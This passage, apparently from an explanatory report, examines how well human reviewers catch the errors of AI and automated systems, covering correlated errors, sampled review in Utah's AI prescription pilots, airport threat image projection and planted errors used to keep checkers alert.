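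The paper describes a hypothetical audit of 1,000 medical cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8% of them, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71%. The clinician is right in 90.5% of all cases, but in only 80% of those the model gets wrong. A correlation of 0.1 between their errors is enough to produce this difference.

An update can make the model more accurate and still increase the number of cases that both the model and the clinician get wrong. Suppose the update fixes many errors that the clinician would have caught, but introduces a few new ones on cases that she also gets wrong. The model's errors fall from 7.5% of cases to 5%, but she now gets 40% of those cases wrong too, up from 20%. Shared errors rise from 1.5% of all cases to 2%, although she is as careful as before.

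Using the AI can also make a person more likely to err where it errs. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and a person is right in 80%, whether or not the AI is right. After she starts seeing its answers, her accuracy rises to 82% where the AI is right and falls to 62% where it is wrong. Her overall accuracy is still 80%, so a manager who tracks only that figure will see no change, but the share of cases that both get wrong has risen from 2% to 3.8%. People may not recognise the problem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats agreement with an AI as independent confirmation when both have relied on some of the same evidence.

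Ruling out overlap in errors takes a lot of data. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number that independence predicts. At the error rates in its example, only 3% of 1,000-case audits would establish with statistical confidence that a pair with independent errors is within this limit. With 20,000 cases, 60% of audits would.

### What a count of errors leaves out

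The remaining errors may be worse than the ones the better machine eliminated. In the comparison above, the total fell from 2% to 0.66%, a factor of three. If the average error then did more than three times as much harm as before, total harm would rise. A new camera at the bottling plant might catch every obvious crack and leave only hairline ones. The worker would then catch a smaller share of the cracks the camera missed, even if she watched as carefully as ever, and a bottle with a hairline crack might burst after it is filled and sealed.

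The gain can also disappear without anyone noticing. If the 99% reliable machine slips to 97% and its supervisor still catches 34% of failures, just under 2% of problems get through, about the same as with the old machine. An ideal observer would need about 530 fully checked cases to tell 99% reliability from 97%.

An organisation may also count on protection that the person no longer gives. If managers assume she still catches 80% of the new machine's errors, they will expect 0.2% of problems to get through, which is less than a third of the true figure. They might then remove another safeguard, or use the machine for work where an error does more damage.

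### Checking everything, a sample or nothing

If a person checks a random share *s* of outputs before they take effect, the share of problems that gets through is

(1 − *r*)(1 − *sd*).

If a machine handles 99% of 10,000 problem cases correctly, it leaves 100 errors. Someone who checks every case and catches 34% of the errors stops 34. Someone who checks a random tenth of the cases will see only about 10 errors, so they stop about 8 if they catch 80% of those, and would stop only about 10 even if they caught them all.

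The 1,000 careful checks can still be a good way to measure the machine's error rate. They would turn up about 8 errors, or about 24 if the error rate tripled. Checking everything inattentively might hide the same change, because people could miss a larger share of errors as errors became more common.

Checking can do harm too, if people change outputs that were right. If the checker wrongly changes a share *w* of the correct outputs, a full check reduces total errors only when

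(1 − *r*)*d* > *rw*.

When the machine is 99% reliable and the person catches 34% of its errors, wrongly changing one in about 290 correct outputs cancels the benefit of checking. Dropping the check may then be reasonable if the machine's error rate is acceptable and somebody still samples its work to detect a decline.

### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

In a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, physicians move from checking all of an AI's prescriptions to checking a sample. Adults with acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and Nolla Health's AI can then prescribe a treatment. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews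 its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

The company's own description, reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), differs in the details. In the first stage, two physicians independently approve each prescription. In the second, reviews take place at least weekly. In the final stage, reviews cover a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

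These stages give patients very different protection. The table supposes that 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, and that reviewers catch half of the errors when they check everything and 80% when they check a sample:

| Review | Wrong prescriptions that reach patients | Corrected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All, before sending | 10 | 0 |
| All, after sending | 20 | 10 |
| 10% sample, after sending | 20 | 1 or 2 |
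| None | 20 | 0 |

By the last stage, the routine sample corrects hardly anything, so patients' main protection is the narrow range of treatments. The AI can choose only from preapproved options, and it doesn't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. The extra review of side effects should also catch some errors, though a cream that doesn't work might not trigger it.

The early stages are long enough to detect a poor system but not a rare danger. An AI that physicians would agree with only 90% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 prescriptions. But 500 patients without a serious adverse event would still be compatible with a rate of about one in 170.

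High agreement, like the high approval rate for Claude Code's requests, could mean people approve without reading. And disagreement doesn't always mean the AI was wrong. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renewed existing prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, but the figure rose to 97% when approval by either the first or a second physician counted. In a better test, physicians would choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and another physician who had seen neither choice would review any disagreements.

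The usefulness of the final sample depends on how many people use the app. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample gives 100 checks a month, so distinguishing 99% from 97% reliability would take more than five months. At 200 prescriptions a month, it would take more than two years, but the pilot lasts only one year.

This problem was harder in Doctronic's pilot because it covered many kinds of drugs. Physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and about 10% at random after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Starting again for each class makes sense because an AI could be reliable with one class and poor with another. But later, a random sample of all renewals might include very few from a rarely used class. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the advocacy group Public Citizen objected to treating renewals as low risk,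 because a patient's condition may have changed or a new medicine may interact with the old one.

Utah leaves Nolla Health responsible for monitoring the acne system. Under the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the arrangement is not an endorsement, and the company may not disclaim legal liability for medical harm from the AI's outputs. The company therefore has a financial reason to keep looking for errors after the required reviews shrink to a sample, at least for errors that patients are likely to trace to the company.

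## Planted errors and other ways to keep checkers alert

A physician who reviews a small sample of an AI's prescriptions may go months without seeing a wrong one, and her record of approvals doesn't show whether she would have noticed one. Planted errors address both problems. Someone mixes artificial errors in with the real items, tells the checker afterwards which ones she caught or missed, and keeps count. At the bottling plant, a supervisor could put cracked bottles with an invisible mark on the belt and have a scanner at the far end remove any the worker missed.

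Feedback on planted errors could also prompt someone who has gradually stopped checking to start again. She may no longer see any of the machine's own errors, but she will get a message when she misses a planted one.

### How many errors to plant

If *N* real items have a prevalence of *p*, the number of planted errors needed to raise prevalence to *t* is

*m* = *N*(*t* − *p*) / (1 − *t*).

With one real error in 1,000 items, it takes about 52 planted errors to reach 5%. The next table shows what an ideal checker would then do if she had a d′ of 2, treated misses and false alarms as equally bad and could not tell planted errors from real ones:

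| Prevalence after planting | Planted errors | Chance of catching the real error | False alarms on the real items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (none planted) | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 0 or 1 |
| 5% | 52 | 32% | 7 |
| 10% | 110 | 46% | 18 |
| 20% | 249 | 62% | 45 |
| 50% | 998 | 84% | 159 |

Reaching 5% therefore means checking 52 extra items and raising about 7 false alarms for a one-in-three chance of catching a single real error. That is worthwhile only if the error would do serious harm. In this model, persuading the checker that a miss is about 53 times as bad as a false alarm would have the same effect without any planting. But Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers that it was imperative not to miss a tool, and they were still too reluctant to report one.

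Measuring how well someone checks can take more planted errors than this. If she catches a share *d* of *m* planted errors, the 95% margin of error on her catch rate is roughly

±1.96 √[*d*(1 − *d*) / *m*].

If a checker catches 80% of 52 planted errors, the 95% margin of error on her catch rate is 11 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 250 planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in her catch rate from 80% to 60%, a manager needs about 80 planted errors before the fall and 80 after it. Planting all 160 at five a month would take 32 months.

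### Threat image projection

Many airports routinely plant errors using a system called threat image projection. The software stores X-ray pictures of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items, and sometimes adds one at a random position in the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports do this to between 1% and 4% of bags.

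A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether it had added an artificial threat to the image. If it had, she has to inspect the image again without the artificial threat, because the bag could also contain a real one. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. If she clears a bag whose image contains an artificial threat, the system records a miss and typically shows her a message.

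Managers use the records to judge screeners. The European Union requires extra training for those whose hit rate falls below a set level, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. In the United States, managers at each airport have to check the scores monthly and send low scorers for retraining, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the federal audit office, GAO. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, also uses the results to replace pictures that nearly everyone spots and to reconsider those that people often miss.

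GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no threat image projection results in fiscal year 2013. TSA said some of the data were missing because staff had turned the system off for long periods on new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million responses by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how repeatable the screeners' scores were, meaning how much of the variation between screeners reflected real differences rather than luck. A repeatability of 0.7, the usual minimum for comparing groups, required 93 to 189 planted images per screener, depending on the half-year. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual, which required 159 to 324 images.

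The average screener saw about 345 planted images in six months, or 58 a month. By the formula that Buser and colleagues used, a score based on one month would have a repeatability of only about 0.4 to 0.6. If US screeners see planted images at a similar rate, monthly checks will send some people for retraining mainly because of bad luck. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) had already recommended pooling more data and using a large library of images that represent real threats well.

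Screeners who score better on planted images also seem to be better at finding real objects. In the airport's covert tests, people tried to get actual prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of the items, and those with better scores on planted images caught more. If an average screener catches 79%, the fitted model implies about 85% for someone one standard deviation above average on planted images and 72% for someone one standard deviation below. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

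### Whether it improves detection of real threats

These results show that threat image projection measures screeners' performance. The study could not test whether it also improves performance, because every screener worked with planted images and there was no group without them for comparison.

Hit rates on the planted images rose over the four years, which could mean that screeners got better at finding threats or that they learned to recognise the pictures. Memory for particular pictures probably explains little of the rise. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, so a screener who saw 345 planted images every six months would have seen each picture fewer than twice on average in four years, usually in a different bag. But screeners may have learned what artificial threats look like in general.

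TSA staff had turned the system off on some machines, which could have provided a natural experiment comparing covert test results on machines with and without planted images. GAO's report contains no such comparison.

Planting artificial threats at the usual rate also may not make a large difference. At this airport, 2.9% of images contained one, and volunteers in laboratory searches still miss many targets when targets are about that common.

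Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted far more targets. In their comparison condition, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements, as in breast screening in Victoria, Australia. In the other condition, only one person read each image at first, and planted targets raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. By the formula above, that takes about 714 planted images per 1,000 real ones. The readers knew about the planted targets and got feedback only on them.

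In the first experiment, people searched for a letter T on a noisy background. Planting probably increased both hits and false alarms, and there was weak evidence that it improved sensitivity. People also searched longer before deciding an image contained no target, averaging 22.8 seconds with planting and 13.5 without.

The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Hits probably increased again, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. In a screening programme, that rise would mean recalling roughly 130 more of every 1,000 healthy women. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

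In Chen and Howe's experiments, one reader with planted targets was about as sensitive as two readers without them, which makes their result a little less discouraging. However, they did not test readers working alone without planted targets, so it is unclear how much the planting contributed. Only 13 or 14 students did the initial reading in each experiment.

### Short bursts of frequent targets

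Planted targets can be grouped in short bursts instead of spread evenly through the work. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted the search. In the bursts, half the images contained a target and the volunteers got feedback. According to Chen and Howe, the volunteers missed no more targets in the low-prevalence stretches than in the bursts. The volunteers also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same.

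Two later studies, one of airport screeners and one of specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts improve sensitivity only in tasks where rarity had already lowered it.

Ten bursts add 400 images to every 1,000 and raise overall prevalence to about 16%. Planting targets evenly would achieve the same prevalence with about 163 extra images. But an organisation can run bursts as separate training sessions, which keeps artificial errors out of real work.

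How often people would need a burst depends on how long the effect lasts. Chen and Howe cite earlier experiments in which the effect faded within a few dozen images. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found that it lasted longer. He analysed about 300,000 judgements of skin lesions by 803 users of the medical labelling app DiagnosUs. Users rated blocks of 80 images, in which either 20% or 50% of the images showed skin cancer, with or without feedback.

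After a block in which 50% of cases were cancers and people received feedback, they were more willing to report cancer in the next block. This effect was equally strong in both halves of the next block and did not depend significantly on the delay between blocks, which ranged from minutes to days. After a block with feedback in which 20% of cases were cancers, people became less willing to report cancer. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. The changes were small to moderate, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, and sensitivity hardly changed.

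Feedback can therefore make things worse if it mostly teaches people that targets are rare. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals looking for fake identity documents, found no support for feedback as a remedy. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every trial added nearly one standard deviation to the shift towards a stricter criterion, perhaps because it repeatedly confirmed that no target was present.

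Threat image projection partly avoids this because screeners get no message when they correctly clear an ordinary bag. A system for checking AI output could do the same by giving feedback only on planted errors and items the checker flags.

### Known answers in data labelling and software review

Companies that pay people to label data often mix in items whose answers they already know. The blood cell experiment by Epping and colleagues included one such image for every two that needed labels. Splitting these known images evenly between blasts and healthy cells raised the overall prevalence of blasts only from 20% to 30%, but that was enough to reduce misses, though it also increased false alarms. Known answers also show a company each person's typical errors, so it can adjust for them even if the person never changes, which it can't do by just telling people to be more careful.

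In software, engineers have used planted faults since the 1970s to estimate how many real faults remain, an approach associated with Harlan Mills of IBM. If reviewers find *s* of *S* planted faults and *n* real ones, the estimated total number of real faults is

*n* × *S* / *s*.

Suppose somebody plants 20 faults, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. The reviewers found three quarters of the planted faults, so if real faults are equally hard to find, there are about 40 real faults and about 10 remain. If the reviewers actually found only half of the real faults, there are 60 and 30 remain, three times the estimate. In a related method, mutation testing, engineers judge automated tests by making many small changes to a program and counting how many the tests detect.

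### Planted errors that look wrong, escape or annoy people

A similar problem affects airports. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners judged about a third of planted images unrealistic. In their own data, screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of real objects in covert tests, so someone who catches 90% of planted threats may catch a smaller share of real ones. Some systems for checked luggage use prepared images of whole bags, so staff can remove unconvincing ones in advance. These systems can also show harmless bags to measure false alarms.

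Screeners may still recognise a test that uses real objects, because they may know the person carrying them. GAO reports that when TSA hired a contractor to repeat covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in tests run by local staff. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and staff at seven of ten airports said they had difficulty finding testers the screeners didn't know.

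Planted images could also create a false sense of security. A screener who presses the button and learns that the system added nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly because these tests remind screeners that a threat can be real.

A wrong figure planted in a real document could reach a client, whereas an artificial threat on a screen can't get onto an aircraft. With 52 planted errors per 1,000 items and a catch rate of 80%, the checker would miss about 10 planted errors and at most one real one. Suppose planting raises her chance of catching the real error from 40% to 80%, which prevents 0.4 errors per 1,000 items. Planting will still let out more errors than it prevents if the organisation leaves in more than about one in 26 of the planted errors she missed. Checkers could work on copies to reduce this risk.

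Reviewers may also resent being tested, especially without their agreement. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system's core, to see whether reviewers would catch them. When this became widely known in 2021, the maintainers stopped accepting contributions from the university and rechecked its earlier ones. The researchers said they had made sure none of the flawed changes got into the software.

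Secrecy may not be necessary, though. Chen and Howe told their readers that they had added many targets and why, and the readers still became more willing to report targets. The European screeners also knew that planted images were used to monitor their performance. Neither study measured resentment, which might be stronger where low scores affect people's pay or jobs.

Some researchers have tried giving false feedback instead of planting errors. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people found more of the rare targets after being told they had missed targets in some images that contained none. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) also reports a benefit. However, in a mammogram experiment by Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to report cancer. At work, a checker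 who went back to an image and found no target would probably stop believing the feedback.

### Handing the task back to the person

Another way to keep people alert is to switch off the automation for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the usual tracking, fuel and gauge tasks in three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the gauges for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only those who had monitored poorly until then had to take over. The control groups' gauges stayed automated throughout.

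All groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that then had a period of manual control caught significantly more failures than the controls over the remaining 40 minutes or so of automation. The result is easier to interpret for the group in which everyone took over, because people chosen for doing badly would probably have improved somewhat anyway, since part of their poor performance was bad luck.

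Manual control may work much like a burst of frequent targets, since the person has to deal with every malfunction. The benefit could also come from practice or a break from monotony. Manual control leaves people without the automation's help for 10 minutes in 90, so an organisation could use it only where they can still do the job safely by hand.

Deliberately varying the machine's reliability is harder to recommend, although people monitored much better under variable reliability in the 1993 experiment. Suppose engineers made a 99% reliable machine drop to 56.25%, the lower level in that experiment, in alternate periods. It would then fail on about 22% of problems overall. Even if people caught 82% of those failures, as they did in 1993, about 4% of problems would be missed, four times as many as if nobody watched the original machine.

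A safer version would only simulate the periods of low reliability. The software would detect a problem, hold back its correction to see whether the person noticed, and step in before any harm. People would experience varying reliability while the real protection stayed the same. Bagheri and Jamieson's results suggest that this could work even if variation itself has no effect, because people who had recently seen frequent failures kept monitoring well. Where a delay of a few seconds is dangerous, the simulation would have to run on a copy of the display.

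### Planted errors in AI output

Almost no trials from 2025 or 2026 seem to have tested whether planted errors help people catch an AI's real mistakes. *EduPanel*, Anthropic, and Dissanayake and colleagues all planted errors, but only to measure how many of them people would catch. None compared people who had regularly encountered planted errors with people who had not.

The closest evidence is that Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers fixed more silent defects after feedback on their first round, which practice could also explain.

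The lack of trials may be partly due to the amount of expert work they would require. Suppose people normally catch 35% of an AI's real errors, and adding planted ones would raise that to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 170 real errors in each group. If 1% of the AI's outputs are wrong, that means 17,000 outputs per group, and experts would have to examine all of them carefully to know which were wrong.

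It is also harder to design convincing planted errors for AI output than for luggage screening. A changed digit or an invented name may be much easier to spot than a plausible argument that rests on a false assumption, and people who practise on the easy kind may get better only at finding that kind. Organisations could instead collect real mistakes that experts have found in the AI's work and mix them in with new items. They would have to update the collection with each new version of the model, because its mistakes may differ from those of earlier versions.
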